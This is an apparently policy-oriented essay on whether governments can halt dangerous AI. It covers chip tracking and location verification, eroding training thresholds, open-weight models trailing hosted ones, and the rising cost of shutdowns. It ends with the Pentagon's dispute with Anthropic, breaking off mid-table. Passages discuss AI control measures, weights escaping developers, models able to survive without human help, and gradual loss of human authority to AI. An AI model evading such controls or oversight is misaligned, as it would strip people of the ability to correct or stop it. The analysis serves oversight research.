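Drills can find copies that a developer has lost track of on its own machines. Copies that other people have are much harder to stop, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train needs only a few to run. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that scores close to the best hosted ones, can run on eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Serving many users at once takes more chips.

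Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips. An authority that wants to prevent large training runs has to watch clusters of 10,000 chips or more, and there can be at most 1,000 of those. To prevent anyone from running a model like Kimi K3, it would have to watch clusters of eight chips, and there could be up to 1.25 million of those.

Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve this. Barnett argues that even tamper-proof records of the whole training run could not prove that every copy was gone. Weights can leak from hardware that seems secure, and the developer has easier access to that hardware than anyone else. Once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks authorities should at least monitor what the developer runs and watch for weights leaving the company. This monitoring may still start too late, after a copy has already left.

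### Ways to control computing power

Most plans for stopping training rely on controlling AI chips, which are physical, expensive and made in very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the possible measures and rates how ready each one is. "High" means no technological hurdles remain, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists. The ratings are preliminary and date from July 2025.

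| Measure | What it does | Rating in July 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Regulates or forbids training above a set number of operations | High | Bills use thresholds to decide which developers they cover; a ceiling on training is only a proposal |
| Chip register | Records who holds each chip, using sales and shipping data | High | Proposed |
| Concentrated data centres | Keeps chips in a few large, declared sites | Medium | Most computing power is already in large sites, but chips are spreading to more countries |
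| Site inspections | Confirm that the chips are where the owner says | High | Nvidia plans its own checks on exported chips |
| Location checks | Make a chip show roughly where it is | Low | In use on some chips; Congress is close to requiring tracking for exports |
| Renewed authorisation | Stops a chip from working unless someone renews its permission | Low | Proposed; early versions need strengthening |
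| Workload monitoring | Tells training from inference, or permitted work from forbidden work | Low | Prototypes and demonstrations |

Location checks have progressed most since then. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, which researchers have demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts an upper limit on the distance between them:

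$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here $t$ is the round-trip time and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may have been busy. The method therefore works best with a trusted server near where the chip should be.

The chip industry was slow to admit that tracking could work. In March 2026 its American trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling to China, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former chip designer, Nvidia's representatives privately told him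 the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can verify a chip's identity and location for US government inspectors, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who do not comply.

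Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can monitor chips but can't stop them, because it only reads data. Nvidia says that neither it nor anyone else can disable its chips remotely, and it told Reuters that "there is no kill switch," as Hassan Mujtaba reported for the technology site Wccftech. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that if Nvidia found a smuggled chip in China, it could perhaps work out how the chip got there but could not turn it off.

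Foster's original plan went further than the Chip Security Act that Congress is now considering. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up without a valid export licence, whereas the Act requires only a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories. The Act isn't law yet, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

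The text may also allow weaker checks than its supporters would like. In the version a House committee passed in March, officials could choose periodic site audits instead of location checks, and they had up to a year to impose either. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, because a predictable inspection is much less useful than a surprise one.

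A larger limitation is that the bill covers only exports, and most AI chips are in American data centres. The bill could keep chips from ending up where nobody can monitor them. But officials would learn almost nothing from it about a training run in Texas, which they could stop only through the developer or the data centre's owner.

The US government has also begun to control who uses large clusters. Since 19 November the Commerce Department has required licences for some chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that an operator may also need a licence for chips it already has if it starts using them to serve such a company. The rule depends on the customer's nationality, regardless of what the customer is training.

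To restrict training without stopping other work, officials would need workload monitoring. Without it, they could either trust the operator's account of what the chips are doing or switch everything off and have inspectors confirm that the machines have no power. A full shutdown would also end useful services that run on finished models. Barnett wants governments to fund research on monitoring that could withstand an attack by a hostile state, which current prototypes could not be relied on to do. The Senate's version of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department study workload monitoring for a year, and any resulting requirement could take two more years, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

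### What "The Closing Window" fears losing

*The Closing Window* starts from a plan in which governments would forbid training above a threshold, gather all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and check that other countries were doing the same. People could still use existing models. Barnett then identifies 15 pathways, in four groups, that could make this plan impossible.

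| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including models that improve by running for longer | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | None |
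| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal to allow foreign inspectors; weak enforcement |

The five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve information or software. With enough effort, a government could recover scattered chips or reduce a company's influence, but nobody can erase public knowledge of an efficient algorithm or recover every copy of weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

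Barnett also maps how the pathways affect one another. Eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, which can in turn lead to its release. This is a good reason to concentrate on training, because an authority that misses smuggled chips or a new algorithm can still act before somebody uses them to build the model, but has few good options once it is built.

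That moment is hard to identify because the definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to build a more harmful one, even if the first is fairly safe to use. On a strict reading, some current models might already qualify, since METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Barnett treats the window as still open, but a critic could fairly ask what evidence would show that it had closed.

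To keep it open, Barnett makes five recommendations:

- Find and track existing AI chips, fit new ones with location checks that cannot be turned off, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it.
- Keep chip manufacturing in few places by limiting exports of the equipment.
- Develop ways to monitor what chips are doing.
- Require AI companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, perhaps with resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.
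- Begin the diplomacy that any lasting restraint would need.

Barnett expects these steps to impose a relatively small burden. That is plausible for reporting and for research on monitoring. Steering small buyers away from owning chips would be a larger burden, because universities and small companies would depend on a few large cloud providers, which could then raise prices or refuse to serve them.

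*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a worldwide halt to making new AI chips, a blunter option that needs no workload monitoring. Rival countries could easily verify the halt because chip factories are few, huge and fragile. But it would also cut off the supply of new chips for every other purpose, and existing chips could still be used to train models.

### How a threshold wears out

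A training threshold counts operations, whereas the danger comes from what the finished model can do. As developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations, dangerous training runs slip below the line. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a run that needs $N_0$ chips today will need

$$N_t = \frac{N_0}{g^t}$$

chips after $t$ years. For a run that needs 100,000 chips today, threefold annual progress gives $100{,}000 / 3^4$, or about 1,200 chips, after four years. Tenfold progress gives 10.

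| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after four years | Years until eight chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6,250 | 13.6 |
| 3 times | About 1,200 | 8.6 |
| 6 times | 77 | 5.3 |
| 10 times | 10 | 4.1 |
| 50 times | Fewer than 1 | 2.4 |

The calculation assumes that the target capability, chip speed and length of the training run stay the same, and that whoever trains the model has the latest methods and data. It also assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate, equally for large and small runs. Faster chips would make the threshold ineffective sooner if it counted chips, but not if it counted operations.

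Nobody knows the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Its estimate is about 9 when it includes only the most efficient models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho found published estimates from 1.1 to 300. Ho's own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50.

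The estimates differ so much because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon score near the maximum on the tests researchers use to compare them. Most estimates also leave out much of the improvement that comes after the main training run.

One of the highest estimates may be the most relevant to a threshold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the minimum compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is the rate that matters to a regulator worried about small clusters. But matching an existing model can be easier than building the first one, because the new model can be trained on the old one's answers. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Nobody can copy a dangerous model this way until one has been built, so a rate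 based on catching up may be too high before then and about right afterwards.

Small clusters might also gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured progress came from two changes that help more as training gets bigger. An earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year, but for very small runs of $10^{16}$ operations it may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. This is only slightly reassuring, because a cluster of 1,200 modern chips running for months performs far more than $10^{16}$ operations, and Ho points out that the paper extrapolates from experiments much smaller than a frontier run.

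A fixed threshold will become outdated whatever the exact rate of progress. To keep covering the same capability, a limit of $10^{26}$ operations would have to fall to about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ after four years if progress is threefold a year, and to $10^{22}$ if it is tenfold. A law needs to let officials lower the limit, which the original FRONTIER Act would not. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the rules, including many that were doing nothing dangerous.

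An eroding threshold can still slow AI development. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Efficiency also triples each year, so leading developers' effective computing power grows 15-fold a year, or about 50,000-fold in four years. If a cap stopped the runs from growing, efficiency gains alone would increase effective computing power 81-fold over the same four years.

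Some critics doubt that training compute is a good guide to danger. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into further training of a smaller model. A model can also become more capable by spending longer on each problem, which uses no extra training compute.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that officials need a threshold only to choose which models to examine, and can then use tests to decide what happens to each one. Barnett and colleagues list capability thresholds next to compute thresholds for this reason, though they rate capability thresholds as less ready. Officials can estimate compute before the model exists, so even if it is a poor measure, it may be more useful for stopping a training run in advance than a good measure that is available only after training.

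### Objections to watching chips and researchers

AI chips are general-purpose computers, and most of their owners will never train a dangerous model. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems the chips power, including those of American allies.

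The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the checks would use security features already in the chips and could not read what a chip is processing. It contrasts the checks with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government design that would have let officials read private communications. Under the bill, companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming that a chip was not where it should be.

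This is a good answer for location checks but not for workload monitoring, which exists to find out what a chip is doing. A monitor that reported only whether a chip was training a large model would be less intrusive than one that copied the data, but the owner would have to trust that it did nothing more. Renewed authorisation raises the further worry that a government could use it to turn off the computers of anyone it disliked.

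Restrictions on research would probably be harder to accept. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require limits on research into more efficient training, because such research would gradually make the threshold ineffective. Enforcing these limits might mean tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Barnett and colleagues also list surveillance of researchers' computers. Much of this research makes AI cheaper for everyone, and few scientists would willingly work under such conditions.

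Barnett replies that the limits should cover only work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and that few people can do that work at the highest level. A small group is easier to track, but the argument fails if AI systems can do the research themselves. Governments would then have to control what existing models work on, which would bring back the problem of monitoring inference.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue for acting early because controlling dangerous models after people have built them would require far more intrusive surveillance. This argument is less persuasive to readers who doubt that such models will be built, because they would be accepting a certain intrusion now to avoid one they think is unlikely to be needed.

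### Open weights and the shrinking lead

Open-weight models are the hardest to contain, and they are not far behind hosted models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by four months on average. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open models, finds that most lag by two to six months. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka uses, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

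The gap is similar or a little wider in hacking, the ability that led to the June order. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

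Judging by these figures, if officials ordered a hosted model withdrawn because of what it could do, and open developers carried on at their usual pace, anyone with enough chips could have a similar ability about half a year later. Officials could use those months to fix vulnerable software or prepare hospitals, but they couldn't expect the stop order to contain the danger for good.

The lag is longer for people with little hardware. On one index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Mozilla says most people who have the largest open models can't run them. This hardware limit offers some protection against ordinary criminals but little against a state or a large criminal group, and it weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch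 found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

Restricting open weights would sacrifice major benefits. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* sets out Mozilla's case that companies can run open models on their own machines, keep sensitive data private and adapt the models to their needs. Competition from open models has also helped cut prices. Performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and now costs about $0.40. Mozilla's technology chief calls its report partly advocacy, but Hugging Face's defence in July is independent evidence that open models can be useful in an emergency, since hosted models refused to help.

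The industry has strongly defended open models. After the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, 235 firms signed a letter against restricting open models, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports. Microsoft and Nvidia signed, and Google and OpenAI signed a day later.

The case for some limit on publishing model weights is that developers lose control of a model once they release it. A developer can repair a hosted model's safeguards, but users can remove the safeguards from an open one, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Technical fixes might one day reduce this conflict between openness and control. Barnett and colleagues mention models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes, but they rate the readiness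 of both as low.

A more practical compromise is to test a model between its announcement and the publication of its weights. That interval has been getting longer, mostly for commercial reasons, according to the analysis by the research firm RedMonk that @IT describes. A government could use the time to check for a short list of severe dangers, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and let through any model without them. Most open models would be delayed by no more than a few weeks. But nearly all of the strongest open models come from China, so an American review could delay their use by American companies without preventing their release.

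## Keeping a shutdown affordable

Shutting down a model can become too disruptive even if the model never leaves its developer's servers. If enough essential services depend on it, the official with the power to shut it down may never dare to, which leaves the power useless even though it is still law.

In simplified form, a stop is worthwhile only if

$$p \times H > K$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model will cause a disaster, $H$ is the harm that the stop would prevent, and $K$ is the cost of stopping. Suppose the harm is 100 and a stop costs 1. A 1% chance of disaster is then enough to justify it. If the cost grows by 40% a year as more services come to rely on the model, the official needs a chance above 5% after five years and about 29% after ten. An alarm that is right 15% of the time would justify a stop for the first eight years but not after that. (These numbers are invented.)

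The harm that a shutdown would prevent may also grow, since more capable models can do more damage. If it grew as fast as the disruption a shutdown causes, an official would need no more evidence than before to justify one. But everyone can see the services that a shutdown breaks, while the official can rarely prove that it prevented a disaster.

### How the cost rises

A shutdown most directly harms businesses that have rebuilt their work around a model. After the June order, Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the Indian software company AppSquadz, said such businesses could lose entire processes, not just an AI feature (NDTV, *90 Minutes To Shutdown*). India's large IT companies use a handful of American models to build systems for clients around the world, so an order from Washington can disrupt a company that has never dealt with the model's developer.

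People can also forget how to do the work. Suppose 15% of an office's staff leave each year and their replacements learn only to work with AI. After five years, only 44% of the staff will have done the job without AI, and after ten years, only 20%. Those who remain will be out of practice. A company can sign a contract with another AI provider in days, but it could take years to train people again.

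Stopping the training of new models could ruin some investors even if every existing service stayed online. Barnett points out that large investments, such as the current construction of data centres, depend on AI continuing to improve. A halt could also hurt a government that had planned its spending around taxes from a growing AI industry. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, which protects users but does little for investors or public budgets. Public opinion could make a shutdown harder or easier, because people may grow attached to AI companions or medical advances, or turn against AI if it takes their jobs.

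Competition discourages companies from keeping people involved. A company that has people approve its AI's decisions can switch the AI off with less disruption, but it pays those people every day, while rivals without them save that money and are worse off only if a shutdown happens. Chief executives said in early 2026 that AI was making 25% of operational decisions and that they expected 48% by 2030, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*. Those figures are rough guesses, and an operational decision might be anything from reordering paper to refusing a loan. Still, few of these executives seem to expect to return decisions to people.

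### Losing authority without a rebellion

These pressures could lead to something worse than an expensive shutdown. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society through small improvements in AI, without the sudden takeover that much of the earlier writing on AI risk describes.

According to this argument, large institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because the institutions need people. An economy needs workers and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can neglect them for long. This need weakens as AI takes over the work. A government that lives off taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and people have less reason to learn skills that nobody will pay for. These changes also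 reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Eventually, people might still be able to vote but be unable to change much by voting.

The argument rests on incentives, and nobody has measured how far the process has gone. Oil offers a partial comparison. Governments that live off oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on the use of AI as stopgaps, since the incentive to replace people would remain. If they are right, the power to stop a model gives a government time, which it has to use to give people another way to influence their institutions.

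Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar argument in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than human rivals, even those using AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. Competition then pushes other companies to do the same, until the market serves machines as much as people. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because "each decision to delegate can make sense on its own terms".

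The consensus in the title is the belief that people will inevitably give up their primacy in this way. Ball thinks this belief is common but rarely spoken aloud. Ball rejects it, but admits that it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge alongside far more intelligent machines. Better safety research would not be enough, because people could hand over authority to AI systems that behave perfectly well.

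A stop order would reveal a shortage of replacements that no single manager could have foreseen. A company that gives its purchasing to an AI model may reasonably expect to hire people or switch to another model if it has to. But if a thousand companies with the same plan lose the same model on the same day, they will all compete for the same few experienced purchasing staff and the same substitute model.

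### Whether people would keep their leverage

Ball argues that people collectively have primacy because no other species seriously competes with them for resources. On this view, they have control to lose even though no person or government directs human affairs. A right to intervene requires much less than control of the world. Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because airlines had other aircraft and most flights could continue. A government similarly needs to be able to stop one AI product while the rest of society carries on.

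*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because a recession, a serious accident or a stop order could interrupt progress. An interruption would also remind companies how much they depend on AI, and some would prepare for the next one. But a government can order a stop only if it can afford one, so this objection to gradual scenarios is no reason to let the cost of stopping rise.

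Institutions might also adapt. In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht asks whether people would keep their leverage, the power to defend arrangements that suit them, if AI did all human work. Optimists such as Mechanize, a company that favours automating every job, expect people to live well without that leverage. They argue that societies have given away more of their wealth as they have grown richer, and that AI should make a comfortable life cheaper. Leicht takes this argument seriously because redistribution kept growing even as small, high-tech armies made popular revolt less of a threat.

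Leicht himself is gloomier, expecting habit and shared values to keep institutions working for only some time after full automation. The institutions would then decay, because the few people who still mattered to the economy would no longer share the risks of working life with everyone else. The rest could not use strikes to win back what they had lost. As a warning, Leicht points to US foreign aid, which cost little and reportedly did a great deal of good, but whose recipients had no leverage when the government cut it.

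Leicht's objection is therefore only partial. On this view, a government could probably still use a stop power for some years after AI had taken over most work, but those years would give little warning that its ability to do so was declining. Leicht doubts that AI is heading for full automation. He would rather strengthen institutions than halt AI research, and he thinks a halt is politically unworkable. Even so, he would slow automation if it outpaced the institutions that have to cope with it.

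### Dependence in 2026

The June order was the closest thing yet to a test of what happens when customers lose a frontier model. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that is probably closer to the number who could use it than the number who relied on it, since it had been public for only three days. Anthropic's other models also stayed online. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that by 9:59 that evening, software that called either of the disabled models received an error message pointing to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

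For some customers the older model wasn't good enough. A writer at ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, had to stop a software project because Opus was much less accurate. Legion argued in its complaint against the government, quoted in Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, that a company cannot regain the ground it loses to competitors during a suspension. Legion had reason to exaggerate in court, but its argument is plausible in an industry that moves this quickly.

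June was still an easy case. It would be much harder to withdraw a model that customers had built their work around for two years, or to withdraw all of a developer's models at once.

Three surveys from before the order suggest that many companies would struggle. IBM's institute surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries. Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, polled 542 American executives who pay for AI. Flanigan (2026) reports the results in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*. Keepit, a backup company, polled more than 300 IT decision-makers (Campus Technology, *Survey*, 2026).

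| Survey | Dependence | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's institute | 81% say a seven-day outage at their main AI vendor would have a severe or critical impact | 9% have an excellent understanding of their AI dependencies; 71% would find it difficult to switch |
| Zapier | 47% would lose at least one key function; a further 27% rely on AI vendors for most or all operations | 42% have contingency plans; 44% use several vendors |
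| Keepit | 33% have only partial control over how their organisation uses AI agents | 94% are confident that their recovery plans cover AI agents; 32% test the plans monthly |

All three sponsors sell products meant to solve the problem, so they benefit from alarming results. Monthly testing is also a demanding standard, and a company that tests twice a year may be reasonably well prepared.

The more convincing evidence comes from companies that have tried to switch AI vendors. In Zapier's survey, 89% of executives thought they could switch within four weeks, but of the two thirds who had attempted a migration, 58% said it had failed or taken much more effort than expected. In IBM's survey, 75% of those who had switched or tried to switch found it difficult. Even a four-week switch would have been too slow in June, when Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks.

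### Losing one provider of three

A country with several AI providers may still be unable to do without one of them. Suppose three equal providers can each serve 100 units of demand and each runs at 80% of capacity, so that total demand is 240. If the government stops one, the other two can serve 200 units between them. The remaining 40 units, about 17% of demand, go unserved. With $n$ equal providers running at a share $u$ of their capacity, the unserved share is

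$$U = 1 - \frac{n-1}{n\,u}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Demand unserved |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Providers run at 90% of capacity | 26% |
| Providers run at 70% of capacity | 5% |
| Providers run at 67% of capacity or less | None |
| There are four equal providers | 6% |
| There are five equal providers | None |
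| The stopped provider has half of all capacity | 38% |
| Only a quarter of the stopped provider's demand can move elsewhere | 25% |
| The order covers two of the three providers | 58% |

Running at 67% instead of 80% would require the three providers to have 20% more capacity in total. Companies might be willing to pay for that. In IBM's survey, 72% of executives said they would accept a 20% cost increase to keep several AI vendors, although a survey answer doesn't commit them to the spending. The larger problem is that each provider has a reason to sell its spare capacity when demand is high. Without a contract or rule requiring providers to hold some back, they would probably have sold it before an emergency came.

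Priorities change who bears the shortage. Suppose a fifth of the demand, 48 units, comes from essential services such as hospitals. If the shortage falls evenly, 8 of those units go unserved. If essential services come first, all 48 are served, and the shortage for everyone else rises only from 17% to 21%. Without a plan, the surviving providers would presumably serve their own customers first, leaving half of the stopped provider's demand unserved. Whether one of its hospital customers was served might depend on how quickly it called.

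Providers could also close the gap by using 17% less computing power per request, for instance by giving shorter answers or moving routine work to smaller models. Everyone would get worse service, but this might be much better than an outage.

### Fallbacks and manual procedures

A company that uses several AI vendors may still have no fallback. In IBM's survey, 73% of companies said they used several vendors intentionally, but IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that the main causes were separate decisions by business units and the needs of different regions. If the finance department uses one model and customer service uses another, each may never have tested the other's model on its own work.

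Sri Lanka Telecom's head of AI, Anil Pradeep Kumara, told IBM's researchers that frequent changes by large cloud companies kept forcing the company to rework its systems. Sri Lanka Telecom therefore built a gateway, a layer of software between its applications and the models, so that it could change models with little disruption. The gateway needs its own backup, since every application now depends on it.

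A fallback must also lack whatever made the stopped model dangerous. In June, Anthropic found that competing models could produce the same results as Fable 5, so an order that treated them all alike would also have removed the obvious substitutes. For much routine work, an older or smaller model may be the safest choice. A hospital, for example, could write appointment letters with a modest open-weight model running on its own machines.

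Some tasks will need people during a shutdown, and staff keep their skills only if they use them. An essential service could have staff handle a small share of ordinary cases without AI every week. It could also switch off its main model for a day without warning and record what fails. Both measures cost money in normal times, and the benefit goes partly to patients and customers, so companies will probably do too little unless regulators require it. The requirement should cover essential services and leave most businesses to decide for themselves.

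In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposes a "leash" that would make an AI system ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, and the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. A manager who had done this every week would be much better prepared to take over after a shutdown.

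Requiring people to approve an AI system's consequential decisions would be expensive. If the system makes 300 such decisions a day and each takes ten minutes to explain, a company needs more than six full-time employees just to approve them. Schulman expects heavy pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down. He also worries that regulators would face pressure to protect jobs that AI should be allowed to do, and compares this to New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. A law could limit both problems by requiring approval only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

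### Priority lists and wind-down plans

Under the US Telecommunications Service Priority programme, hospitals, emergency services and similar organisations register important telephone and internet lines in advance, and phone companies must repair those lines first after a disaster. CISA manages the programme, and the AI Kill Switch Act would also make it responsible for emergency stop orders, so it could plausibly run a similar list for AI. The list would have to cover particular uses instead of whole organisations, because a hospital needs its system for detecting drug interactions more urgently than the AI its marketing department uses.

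The developer's side of the plan could follow an example from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write "living wills" explaining how each could go through a rapid and orderly bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. An AI developer's version might list the essential services that use each model, name substitutes that those customers have tested, and set the order in which services would close. The developer would also need to set aside money to pay staff and keep the servers secure while revenue was falling.

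When a bank fails, another bank can usually take over its accounts and payments, but nobody can take over a model that the government has stopped for being dangerous. The developer has to move its customers to rivals instead, and those rivals would need to agree beforehand to take them and to keep enough capacity free.

Plans can also reduce the cost to investors by making intervention more predictable. Rasser argues that companies can estimate what a scheduled review will cost, whereas a sudden shutdown exposes them to losses with no clear limit. He adds that unpredictable cut-offs give customers a reason to choose Chinese models. A published procedure would let lenders take the risk into account before they paid for the next data centre, though it wouldn't protect investors who had bet on uninterrupted progress.

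Even a detailed plan may go unused. Swiss authorities had prepared one for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was collapsing in March 2023, they arranged a hurried takeover by its rival UBS instead, partly because they feared the plan would set off a wider crisis. Officials who had never tried an AI developer's plan might well have the same fear. They could have the developer carry out part of it for real each year, such as moving one group of essential customers to a rival for a day, and publish how many of those customers could keep working.

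## Preventing misuse of the power

Making an AI model easier to stop also makes it easier to stop for a bad reason. An official who can switch off a company's main product can threaten the company over a critical essay, a political donation or a refusal to help with surveillance. The official could also protect an ally by leaving its model on sale while a rival's is under review. A government could take control of the technology by letting companies operate only if they do what it wants.

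The risk of misuse is the strongest objection to a right to intervene, partly because better engineering can't resolve it, since a more reliable switch is also more reliable for someone who wants to abuse it.

The best evidence comes from 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label shut Anthropic out of military purchasing but did not stop any model, so the public could still use Claude. The case still shows how officials used a national security power against an American AI company they were arguing with, and how two courts judged their actions.

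### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next:

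- On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits.
- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if it had nothing to do with the military.
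- On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day.
- On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in military systems and the other that it was essential to national security. They make more sense as bargaining than as a judgement about danger.

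The measures quickly led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. The company expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in force.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. Judge Rita Lin in California heard the challenge to one designation, together with the challenges to the 27 February announcements. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other.

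| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
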